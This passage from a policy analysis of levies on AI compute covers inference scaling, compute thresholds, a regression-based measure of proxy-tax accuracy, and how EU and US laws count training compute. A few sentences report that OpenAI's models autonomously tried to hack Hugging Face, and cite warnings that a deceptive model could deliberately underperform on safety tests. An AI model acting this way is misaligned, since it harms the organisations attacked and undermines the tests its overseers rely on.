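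AISI's *More compute, more capability* later converted such results into time horizons. A model's 80 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes four times out of five. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

That is almost three doublings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, before the latest models beat that trend. At that rate, a twentyfold increase in tokens was worth about 13 months of progress, which is longer than the delay of up to 7.6 months that a 100 percent levy might cause. But the 14-hour figure is uncertain, because the longest task in the set took 12 hours and few others came close.

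Models also made large gains on longer attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI now estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and the person running the model needed no special technical skill. AISI found that no model could complete the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed this ability.

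McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether the pattern extended beyond cybersecurity. They tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. Models could submit answers repeatedly and summarized their earlier work when they ran short of space. Larger budgets helped substantially on several tests, but on the medical one every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The techniques were deliberately simple, so a determined user might do better. But in the cybersecurity tests, models received confirmation when they succeeded and faced no active defenders, which made the tests easier than many real attacks.

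Extra inference may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents solved more hacking problems as their budgets grew, but did not get meaningfully better at investigating security incidents. The comparison uses only one benchmark for each side, so it is an early sign at most.

A levy could increase or reduce these hidden capabilities. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a levy that actually held back training might also limit how much capability users can add later by buying more tokens. But if a developer makes up for less training by teaching its model to work longer on each task, a short test will miss more of the model's capability. Regulators can reduce this problem by testing with the budget a serious attacker would have. Ord notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already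 requires developers to account for inference compute.

### Whether slowing the frontier is enough

Supporters of a tax can argue that it reduces danger even if developers use all of these methods to avoid it. A distilled model needs a teacher model to learn from, open-weight developers have less to copy when leading developers advance more slowly, and extra inference compute helps a better-trained model more. Delaying the most capable models would therefore delay much of the progress that depends on them.

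The argument is sound if the levy causes a delay. By the earlier figures, a 100 percent levy sets a developer with a fixed budget back by roughly three to eight months. Since open-weight models trail in cybersecurity by only four to seven months, even three months could help defenders who know what to prepare for. But a developer racing to a fixed target may avoid most of the delay, and an untaxed foreign rival faces none. A 1 percent levy would make no noticeable difference.

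The right charge per FLOP is also hard to set. A per-unit charge works best when each unit does about the same harm. A ton of carbon dioxide, for example, warms the planet by the same amount whichever car emits it. The harm from training an AI model may instead depend on how many similar models already exist. The first model to reach a new level of capability shows rivals that the level is possible and exposes the world to risks that nobody has managed before. The tenth model at that level may add much less danger.

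Suppose the first model causes $1 billion of expected harm and each later one causes $20 million. At the illustrative price, a 100 percent levy charges the first developer $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A follower a year later needs a third of the compute and pays $33 million. The first developer therefore pays only a tenth of the harm it causes, while the follower pays more than the harm it causes. Raising the rate tenfold would correct the first charge but raise the follower's to $330 million. Zvi's rising rate would help only if new capabilities always came from the largest runs.

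Recent experience partly contradicts this objection. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones" in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, in 1 of 10 attempts, after UK AISI and CAISI had recorded successes by four publicly released closed models. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and because its weights are open, people can run it outside its developer's control. A later model like this may add more danger of misuse than the first.

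The objection is more convincing for loss of control, which can happen before a developer releases anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's models tried to hack into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack, so the spread of AI capabilities can help defenders too. A tax per FLOP would be the same for two training runs of equal size, even if one produced an unfamiliar and poorly controlled model and the other produced a model that anyone could download.

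| Response to a levy | Danger reduced | Danger moved | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training less | New capabilities arrive up to several months later under a 100 percent levy | To untaxed rivals, who can narrow the gap or take the lead | Weak, because it comes from economic models |
| Better algorithms | Little directly, though leaders can build stronger defenses | To more developers, and possibly to the period after repeal | Strong that capabilities spread within months, weak that a levy speeds this up |
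| Distillation | Everyday users rely less on the largest models | To small models on private computers, often with weaker refusals | Moderate on lost safeguards, weak on which dangerous skills students keep |
| Inference scaling | Fewer copies run at once, and widespread use costs more | To users with large budgets, whose results a short test can miss | Strong in simulated cyberattacks, mixed in other fields |

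## How well training compute still tracks danger

If developers can cut a model's training compute without making it less capable, a FLOP count becomes a less useful measure of how dangerous the model is. This matters for a levy and for the European and Californian rules that use training compute as a threshold. Two papers from 2024 set out the main arguments for and against using compute this way, and parts of both can now be checked against newer data.

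### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available measure for picking out general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before training starts and calculate it before release, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Cloud providers can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing its code or data.

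Heim and Koessler's most important claim, for the purposes of a tax, is that compute is hard to reduce. If the architecture and training algorithm stay fixed, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model. Benchmark scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer could make a model do badly on a particular benchmark without really weakening it. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, but they regard this as natural progress, not circumvention.

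They also concede that compute predicts risk only through a series of loose links, from compute to a model's loss, from loss to its capabilities, and from capabilities to its risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" and would use thresholds mainly to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, which a developer could drop if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

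### The case against

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing." Hooker points to the rapid improvement of small models. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

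That comparison makes compute look like a worse guide than it is, because it counts parameters instead of FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training Llama took about a fifth of the compute used for Falcon. Llama was still the better model despite using less compute, but the two models differed much less in compute than in parameter count.

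Hooker's other objections don't depend on this comparison. Two models can have the same FLOP count even if only one has had safety training. Developers can add search tools, longer inputs or extra inference after training without changing the count. Governments had not specified how to count compute for a mixture-of-experts model or for several models working together, which left room for manipulation. They also had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as the threshold. Scaling laws predict loss rather than ability, so they offer little help with that choice, except perhaps in programming, where ability has grown fairly steadily over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

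Hooker in turn concedes that a FLOP count stays the same whatever hardware a developer uses, and that cloud providers might be able to infer it. She also accepts that some risks grow with scale, since larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, although both problems appear far below the legal thresholds. She would keep compute as one part of a broader index of risk. Both papers reject compute as the only measure of danger, but Heim and Koessler think it is good enough for deciding which models to examine first.

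### What has happened since

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the grounds that the most capable models at the time were also the ones trained with the most compute. That pattern broke in 2025 with GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link to be gradual, but this change was faster. They also predicted that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of compute growth. That prediction looks more accurate so far, because the roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute was smaller than the jump between full GPT generations. Their advice to count only pre-training compute no longer works well, because post-training compute is not always small by comparison anymore.

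The largest statistical test comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With y as a model's score, written as a fraction, they estimated

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

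A model that scores 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times more compute, if nothing else changed.

Compute accounted for only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, and about 45 percent among ten major developers. Much of the rest came from differences between individual models. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times more effectively than one at the 10th.

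At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. They took the top-scoring models from the first and last periods and used their equation to calculate how much of each score came from compute, rather than measuring a correlation across many models. The top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold between those periods, so a large share is unsurprising. Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Compute is therefore a good guide to what it takes to build a model much better than any before it, but it doesn't reliably show which of two models with similar compute is more capable.

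Other data are consistent with this. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds that scores on the GPQA science test rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Scores on difficult mathematics problems rise by about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperform older ones trained with the same compute. The data leave out o1 and many other top models because there are no estimates of their compute.

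Two features of this research tend to overstate the link between compute and capability. First, Epoch AI notes that capability correlates strongly with release date as well as with compute. Newer models also tend to be larger, so a simple correlation can attribute gains to compute that came from better methods. Second, when Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute adds to capability, they excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute might distort the result. That makes sense in a study of algorithms, but a levy would encourage developers to use distillation.

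Even measuring compute is harder in practice than in theory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could already support rough checks, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns.

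### Narrow models

A model built for one dangerous subject may need very little compute. According to Heim and Koessler, specialized biological tools, such as those that predict protein structures, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. The revoked American executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

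At the illustrative price, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs $100,000, so a 100 percent levy would add $100,000, a thousandth of the levy on a general-purpose model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A special rate for biological models would require a definition of them, and developers could train models that fall just outside it. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid the American definition by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

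It is less clear how dangerous these models are. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times more compute than the special threshold, but Hooker sees no sign that models of this kind pose a decidedly different risk from their predecessors. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, because data quality matters more there and researchers know less about how capability grows with compute. Even if a model of this size were dangerous, a levy per FLOP would do little to discourage developers from training it.

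### How much of an ideal tax a proxy can achieve

A levy gives developers a reason to further weaken the link between training compute and danger, because cutting the FLOP count saves them money whether or not the model becomes less dangerous. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* says thresholds have a similar effect, adding "yet another incentive to find ways to use less compute."

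Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, offer a way to calculate what a weaker link costs. An ideal corrective tax charges each product exactly the harm it does. A tax on a proxy charges some products too much and others too little. Call the error for product j e_j, the tax minus the harm. In the simplest case, where buyers don't switch between products, the loss compared with the ideal tax is

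loss = ½ · s · Σ e_j²

where s is how much sales of a product fall for each extra dollar of tax. The errors enter as squares because doubling an error doubles the number of sales that it distorts, and also doubles the average loss on each of them.

The best tax on the proxy is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. An ordinary regression of harm on the proxy finds exactly that line. Its R², the share of the variation in harm that the line explains, is

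R² = 1 − Σ (harm − fitted tax)² / Σ (harm − average harm)²

Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the proxy tax achieves. Benefit here means the improvement over a flat tax, which charges every product the average harm.

Suppose there are four types of AI model, trained with 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Their danger scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each point stands for $100 million of expected harm per model. If the tax is $100 million at 10^24 FLOP and rises by $100 million with every tenfold increase in compute, it equals each model's expected harm. A regression of danger score on the logarithm of compute has an R² of 1.

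Now the developer of the third model distills it from an existing teacher and needs only 10^25 FLOP. The developer of the fourth also cuts training to 10^25 FLOP and makes up for the lost capability with inference scaling. All four models are as dangerous as before.

| Danger score | Original compute | Ideal tax | New compute | Best tax on new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^24 FLOP | $100 million | 10^24 FLOP | $100 million |
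| 2 | 10^25 FLOP | $200 million | 10^25 FLOP | $300 million |
| 3 | 10^26 FLOP | $300 million | 10^25 FLOP | $300 million |
| 4 | 10^27 FLOP | $400 million | 10^25 FLOP | $300 million |

Three models now have the same compute, so the tax on each must be the same. The most accurate amount is $300 million, their average harm. This is $100 million too much for the second model and $100 million too little for the fourth. In units of $100 million, the squared errors add up to 2, compared with 5 for a flat tax of $250 million per model, so R² falls to 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

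The legislature gets that 60 percent only if it recalculates the tax. Under the old schedule, all three models at 10^25 FLOP would pay $200 million, and the squared errors would add up to 5, making the tax no better than the flat one. But recalculating the tax raises the charge for a tenfold increase in compute from $100 million to $200 million, which gives developers more reason to economize again.

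With no tax at all, the squared errors would add up to 30. Measured from there, the flat tax achieves 83 percent of the ideal benefit and the recalculated compute tax 93 percent, so an R² of 0.6 does not mean that 40 percent of the benefit of having a tax has disappeared. A weak proxy mostly makes the tax worse at charging dangerous models more than safe ones.

The example also taxes the logarithm of compute, whereas most proposed levies would charge for each FLOP. The tax on the fourth model would then be 1,000 times the tax on the first, although the fourth is only four times as dangerous. Even with the best possible fixed fee added, R² would be 0.68 before any developer responded to the tax.

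Low values occur in real policies. In a 2018 working version of their study, Jacobsen and colleagues compared cars' official fuel ratings with their lifetime carbon emissions and found an R² of 0.29. Cars with the same rating differ greatly in how far people drive them before scrapping them. How heavily people use an AI model may matter similarly.

Nobody has data on the harm done by hundreds of AI models, so any comparable figure for training compute is a guess. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in capability. If capability explains 80 percent of the variation in danger, and compute affects danger only through capability, then compute explains about 26 percent of the variation in danger (an R² of 0.26). Using the figure for major developers instead of 32 percent raises this to 36 percent.

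### Drift and avoidance

Even without a tax, training compute would become a worse guide to danger over time, and this is easy to mistake for avoidance. Better methods make models below a threshold more dangerous, while growing budgets push more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26.

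Drift leaves R² unchanged if it affects all models in the same proportion. If better methods cut the compute of all four models in the example to a third, their order and spacing on a logarithmic scale stay the same, so R² remains 1. The legislature only has to lower the point at which the tax starts. Drift lowers R² somewhat when old and new models exist side by side. If the third and fourth models came out two years after the others, with methods nine times more efficient, R² would be 0.91.

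Avoidance weakens the link between training compute and danger more because some developers avoid the tax more than others. The developers with the largest tax bills have the most to gain from reducing their compute, and their models are often the most dangerous. Only some of these developers have a teacher model or a product suited to inference scaling.

A levy might not cause a fall in R² this large. In the economic model with a fixed target, a 100 percent levy cuts training compute by only 29 percent. If only the third and fourth models' training compute fell by that much, R² would still be 0.999. The fall to 0.6 requires cutting one model's compute tenfold and the other's a hundredfold. A levy might cause cuts that large if a developer was already close to choosing distillation, or if a cutoff made the saving unusually large. But OpenAI cut its pre-training sharply without a tax, so a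 fall in R² after a levy began would not show that the levy had caused it.

Heim and Koessler's distinction between natural progress and circumvention is hard to maintain here. A developer that adopts a better algorithm to save tax has done both, and the FLOP count is the same whatever the developer's motive.

### When the R² rule fails

Jacobsen and colleagues' R² result applies to a short period in which they assume that technology does not change and no products enter or leave the market. The example avoids this limitation by comparing the market before and after developers respond, but R² leaves out the cost of the response. When a developer replaces training with a larger amount of inference, the extra compute is a further loss.

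Another condition is that the harm from each unit of a product stays fixed. This condition fails if later models with a new capability add less danger than the first model to have it, or if the tax encourages distillation that weakens safeguards.

The method is least reliable when the harm could be catastrophic. If the fourth model's danger score is 400 instead of 4, because it has a small chance of causing a disaster, R² is 0.60 before the developers respond and 0.11 afterwards. The best tax on each of the three models at 10^25 FLOP would then be $13.5 billion, which is far more than the $200 million of harm the second model does but only a third of the harm expected from the fourth. Paying the tax would not undo a disaster either. Jacobsen and colleagues also assume that sales respond linearly to the tax over the relevant range, which is implausible for a tax that would stop most developers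 from training at all.

R² overstates the benefit of the tax if buyers readily switch between models with similar compute, as they probably do between rival frontier models. It understates the benefit if buyers readily switch between models with similar tax errors. Both could be true of AI, so it is unclear whether R² overstates or understates the benefit overall. The regression should give more weight to products whose sales respond more strongly to the tax.

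All this makes R² more useful for comparing tax bases than for predicting what any one tax would achieve.

### A filter and a price

A measure of danger can be good enough for choosing which models to test even when it is too weak to set a tax. Suppose a regulator tests every model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, at $1 million per test. It tests the second, third and fourth models in the original example, and the same three after the developers respond and R² falls to 0.6. The tests can then show that the second model is less dangerous than the others. Testing that model unnecessarily costs $1 million, whereas the recalculated tax overcharges its developer by $100 million.

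A compute threshold can work as a filter as long as few dangerous models fall below it, even if danger doesn't rise steadily with compute. If the regulator had set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the two most dangerous models would have escaped testing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* discusses this risk for models that rely on extra inference.

Regulators can also correct a filter's mistakes. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. A tax office could offer similar appeals, but it would then have to put a dollar value on each model's danger, which a compute tax is mainly meant to avoid.

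The filter is useful only if the tests that follow it are reliable. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer could deliberately make its model underperform on them, or a deceptive model could do so itself. They also argue that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final requirements. Such requirements also give developers less reason to avoid them. A developer would be unlikely to redesign a $100 million training run to escape a $1 million test, but it might if it expected the test to delay the model's release by several months.

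## Which tax designs close these routes

A legislature that wants to tax compute despite these weaknesses can extend the tax beyond training, or keep it on training and write stricter rules about what counts. It could also base the tax on something else, such as sales, research budgets or test results. Each of these designs still leaves developers some way to reduce what they owe.

### What each tax base misses

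The table compares seven tax bases. "Cuts the tax" means that a developer using the method owes less for an equally capable model.

| Tax base | Better algorithms | Distillation | Inference scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Cuts the tax | Cuts the tax, most of all with an old or foreign teacher | Untaxed |
| All FLOP | Cuts the tax | Cuts the tax, but running the teacher is taxable | Taxed like training |
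| Chips or chip-hours | Cuts the tax, as do faster chips and software | Same as for all FLOP | Taxed like training |
| Electricity | Cuts the tax, as do more efficient chips | Same as for all FLOP | Taxed like training |
| Tokens sold | No tax on training to cut | No tax on training, though answers bought from a teacher may be taxable | Taxed if customers pay for the extra tokens |
| Data-center receipts | Cuts the tax | Same as for all FLOP | Taxed like training |
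| Total research spending | Cuts the tax only if the whole budget falls | Cuts the tax only if the whole budget falls | Untaxed when customers use the model |

Chip-hours are easier to check than FLOP because they appear on invoices. But Nvidia's newer chips do more than twice as much computation per hour as the H100, so an hourly tax would favor companies with the newest chips unless the law weighted each hour by the chip's speed. A tax on buying chips is simpler, but its effect on each training run is small. At Bornstein and Bedi's price of $30,000 per H100, the 30,000 chips in the illustrative run cost $900 million, and a 10 percent tax would raise $90 million. Those chips could complete about 15 such runs in four years, so the tax would add about $6 million to the cost of each.

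Utilities already meter electricity, but electricity is a small part of training costs. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposal to charge data centers 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce pollution, which would add about $4.7 million to the illustrative run. Matching a 100 percent levy would take about $1.10 per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times what American industry usually pays. Unless the tax office could separate the electricity used for AI, this rate would also apply to every other use of the same building.

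A sales tax on rented compute misses companies that run their own data centers. Faivre and Cen suggest covering internal use as well, but this works only with a charge per unit of compute, because a company that uses its own servers pays no price that could be taxed at a percentage. They also point out that a tax on tokens misses most of the work of developing a new model. But a token tax can be based on where the customer is, so a company can't avoid it by moving its servers abroad.

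Another difficulty with taxing only training is telling it apart from inference. According to Ansari, software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. A tax on all compute doesn't require this distinction. Meters on chips could cover hardware that cloud billing records miss, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

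### One rate for all compute

Suppose the levy applies to training and inference at the same rate. In the economic model used earlier, the developer's cost becomes

cost = (1 + t)(T + QI)

The tax raises the price of both inputs by the same proportion, so the cheapest mix is still T / (QI) = a / b. A developer with a fixed target therefore builds the same model as it would without the tax. At a rate of 100 percent, it still spends $100 million each on training and inference, and it pays $200 million in tax. If the legislature wanted only the $71 million that the training levy raised, a rate of about 35 percent would be enough, and the developer would not spend the extra $12 million on compute that it spends under that levy.

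If the developer can choose its capability freely, a 100 percent tax on both training and inference compute halves its use of each. Capability falls by 0.69(a + b). When a = b, this is twice the fall under a tax on training alone.

A levy on all compute still rewards better algorithms. If a method halves the training compute needed for any given result, the developer with a fixed target saves $59 million without a levy, $83 million under the training levy and $117 million under the levy on all compute. The last figure is the highest because a developer with a better-trained model can also cut its inference, which this levy taxes. The levy also rewards methods that reduce the compute needed for inference.

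Its main drawback is that it falls mostly on harmless use. In the example, the $100 million of inference pays for 50 billion queries, so the levy adds 0.2 cents to each. If one query in a million helped someone plan an attack, those 50,000 queries would bear $100 of the tax and ordinary users would pay the rest. An attempt at the simulated network attack described earlier cost about $85 with a leading closed model, and doubling that price would not stop a serious criminal.

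### What current laws count as training

A levy on training needs a definition of training compute. Existing safety laws have such definitions, although none of those laws is a tax.

The European Union has the most detailed rules for counting training compute. The AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add it up. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a developer counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and for generating training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

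The guidelines leave out the compute used for training a teacher model, safety tests, failed experiments with generated data, and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. These exclusions make sense for a threshold meant to identify capable models. In a tax, they would leave the distillation route mostly open and exempt the experiments developers use to find better algorithms. By the earlier calculation, exempting experiments gives developers the strongest incentive to look for them.

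The guidelines also accept estimates within 30 percent of the true figure. That is good enough to show that a model is far above 10^25 FLOP, but on the illustrative run it could change the tax by $30 million. One method that the guidelines allow is to calculate compute as

C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, H is their maximum speed and U is the share of that speed they achieved. An auditor can check the first three against invoices and product specifications. For U, the auditor depends on the developer's records. A developer that reported 30 percent instead of 40 would cut its levy from $100 million to $75 million. A meter on the chip could measure the operations directly, but it couldn't apply the exclusions, because a failed experiment looks the same to a meter as a successful one.

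California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Its definition doesn't mention the teacher models used in distillation.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. At the illustrative price, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost $10 million and be covered. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student would cost about $3.5 million and would not be covered, even if its teacher had qualified as a frontier model. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027, to bring it closer to California's law, so it is safer to treat this clause as an example of drafting than as current law.

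In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that Pistillo and Villalobos analyzed. Their proposed fixes are still useful because a tax on training compute would have the same gaps.

### Fine-tuning and the 15 percent rule

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of a model's pre-training compute, from large-scale retraining labelled as fine-tuning.

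They arrived at this figure by looking for the smallest increase in compute that would produce a detectable improvement. From the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, they estimated that the standard deviation of a model's loss is about 1 percent. A fall of 2 percent is therefore unlikely to be chance. They then assumed that loss shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the compute must grow by a factor of

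0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they rounded up to 15.

The calculation has a weakness, because the scaling law's exponent of about 0.15 describes only the part of the loss that training can remove. For the model with 90 billion parameters, that part is 0.23 out of a total loss of 1.92, so cutting it by 2 percent lowers the total by only about a quarter of a percent. To lower the total by 2 percent without adding parameters, the developer would need about 2.8 times the original compute.

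Detectable changes in loss are also a poor guide to new abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a training method that greatly improved some skills with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. So 15 percent is a convenient cutoff, but there is no good evidence that new abilities begin there.

In the European Union, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that modifies its own model has no such allowance and adds all the compute it uses to the model's total.

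Any percentage cutoff works badly in a tax because it gives the largest exemption to whoever modifies the largest model. With a cutoff of 15 percent, a company could add up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26 and avoid $15 million in tax. A company starting from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could avoid only $150,000. A better design would tax developers on all further training of their own models and exempt a fixed amount for everyone else, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, which is worth $1 million in tax. Almost all small companies and universities would then owe nothing, and the tax office would not have to track every modified model. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified models based on Llama alone at the end of 2024.

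### Expanded models, teachers and generated data

A developer can also enlarge an existing model by adding parameters and continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The European rule adds the compute that trained the original model to the larger model's total, which is easy to administer if the developer kept records. But in one experiment, expanding a small model saved about half the compute, and the small model took only 1 percent of the total, so counting it would recover almost none of the saving.

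Pistillo and Villalobos would instead lower the legal threshold for expanded models. A levy could do the equivalent by multiplying the developer's compute. Savings of 20 to 76 percent imply multipliers from 1.25 to 4.2, so any single multiplier would often be far too high or too low. The tax office would need experts to examine each case. It would probably do better to treat expansion like any other efficient method and accept the loss.

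Distillation causes larger revenue losses, since the student model in the earlier example owes $10 million instead of $100 million. The tax office could assume that every student would have needed ten times as much compute without a teacher and charge $100 million, with a credit if the developer proves that someone has already paid tax on the teacher. This would remove the advantage of using an old or foreign teacher. But if distillation reduced compute only 2.5-fold, as in the MiniLLM comparison, a fair charge would be $25 million.

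A credit also requires a register of models on which developers have paid tax, a rule for dividing each payment among student models, and evidence of where training data came from. That evidence is the hardest to get, because a few billion tokens can be enough for distillation and a company that copied a competitor's model in breach of its terms is unlikely to declare it.

Generated data is easier to include, because a developer usually produces it on its own chips. In the earlier example with ten attempts for each one kept, the European rule would tax all 26 operations per parameter for each kept token, not just the six used in training. The same approach would cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The developer would need to log which inference later fed into training.

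The European rule has two gaps that a tax would give developers more reason to exploit. It doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A developer, or its affiliate abroad, could publish generated answers and train on them without counting the compute used to generate them, though competitors could use the answers too. The rule also doesn't specify how to treat the compute behind answers that a company first generated for paying customers and later used for training.

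Pistillo and Villalobos also propose a rule for inference at deployment. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP used 1,000 times more inference per request than normal, they would treat it as if it had been trained with about 10^26 FLOP. Under a 100 percent levy, its developer would owe $100 million instead of $1 million. However, users often decide how long a model works, and can do so months after its release. The tax office would have to monitor how people use the model, which is much more work than measuring a training run. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the rule would be hard to enforce in mathematics and coding, where hundreds of smaller models could become relevant.

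### Raising the rate as methods improve

None of these repairs stops better algorithms from eroding the levy. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and a tax law could similarly raise its rate on a schedule. To keep the cost of training a given model at twice its original level, the rate after y years would have to satisfy

1 + t = 2 · g^y

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. At g = 3, this gives the rates of 500 percent after one year and 1,700 percent after two mentioned earlier.

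This tax is hard to set correctly because nobody knows g precisely. Suppose the legislature assumes that g is 3, and the model originally took $100 million of compute. If methods improve twofold a year, then after two years the model takes $25 million of compute and costs $450 million including tax, instead of the intended $200 million. If they improve sixfold a year, it costs $50 million including tax. An independent institute could estimate g each year, but its estimate would be too low if developers kept their best methods secret.

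Indexing would also turn a moderate levy into a very strict one. A developer with a fixed budget of $200 million, tax included, could buy $100 million of compute in the first year. Two years later it could buy only $11 million, and methods nine times as efficient would only bring it back to the same capability. Its models would not improve unless its budget grew or hardware prices fell. Some people would welcome such a freeze, but it goes much further than a fixed levy that delays progress once by several months. Indexing would also be hard on universities that use older methods.

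If the indexed levy covered only training, it would push developers strongly toward inference. With a fixed target and a = b, a rate of 1,700 percent cuts training compute by 76 percent and raises inference per query 4.2-fold. Indexing therefore makes more sense for a levy on all compute, but at that rate the levy would add 3.4 cents in tax to a query that costs 0.2 cents.

### Taxing tokens

In *Position*, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez argue for taxing tokens. They want to replace revenue that governments could lose as AI takes over paid work, and to let countries without large AI companies share in the gains. Providers would pay a percentage of what they charge for tokens to the government of the country where the customer is. Only large companies would owe the tax. Sales to other businesses would be exempt, so the tax would not distort how companies produce things.

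Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on FLOP may be easier to audit and that several laws already use FLOP counts. Their two main objections are that a FLOP count gives less detail about how people use AI and that better methods shrink the tax base. If a provider halves the compute needed to write the same 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax falls by half, although the tokens replace as much human work as before.

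This second objection is right about FLOP, and it also applies to a tax meant to reduce danger. But their own tax has a milder version of the same problem, because it is a percentage of the price. If competition makes the provider pass on its savings and halve its price, the tax on each token also halves. Only a fixed charge per token would stay the same, but tokens differ in size between models and languages.

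A token tax would also be hard to enforce. A dishonest provider could underreport its tokens, including the hidden ones that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies first try to verify the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount for its type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system. They acknowledge that the first two steps are unsolved research problems, so for now the tax would depend on inspections, which companies are likely to resist. The tax would also miss businesses that run open-weight models on their own computers, because nobody sells them tokens.

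If the goal is to reduce danger, the larger problem with a token tax is that it encourages more training. In the economic model with a fixed target and a = b, a 10 percent tax on inference raises training compute and lowers inference per query by about 5 percent each. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a token tax and a FLOP tax could work together. If the two raised the cost of inference and training by the same proportion, they would act like the single levy on all compute and leave the mix of training and inference unchanged. The exemption for business customers would make this hard.

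### Tradable allowances

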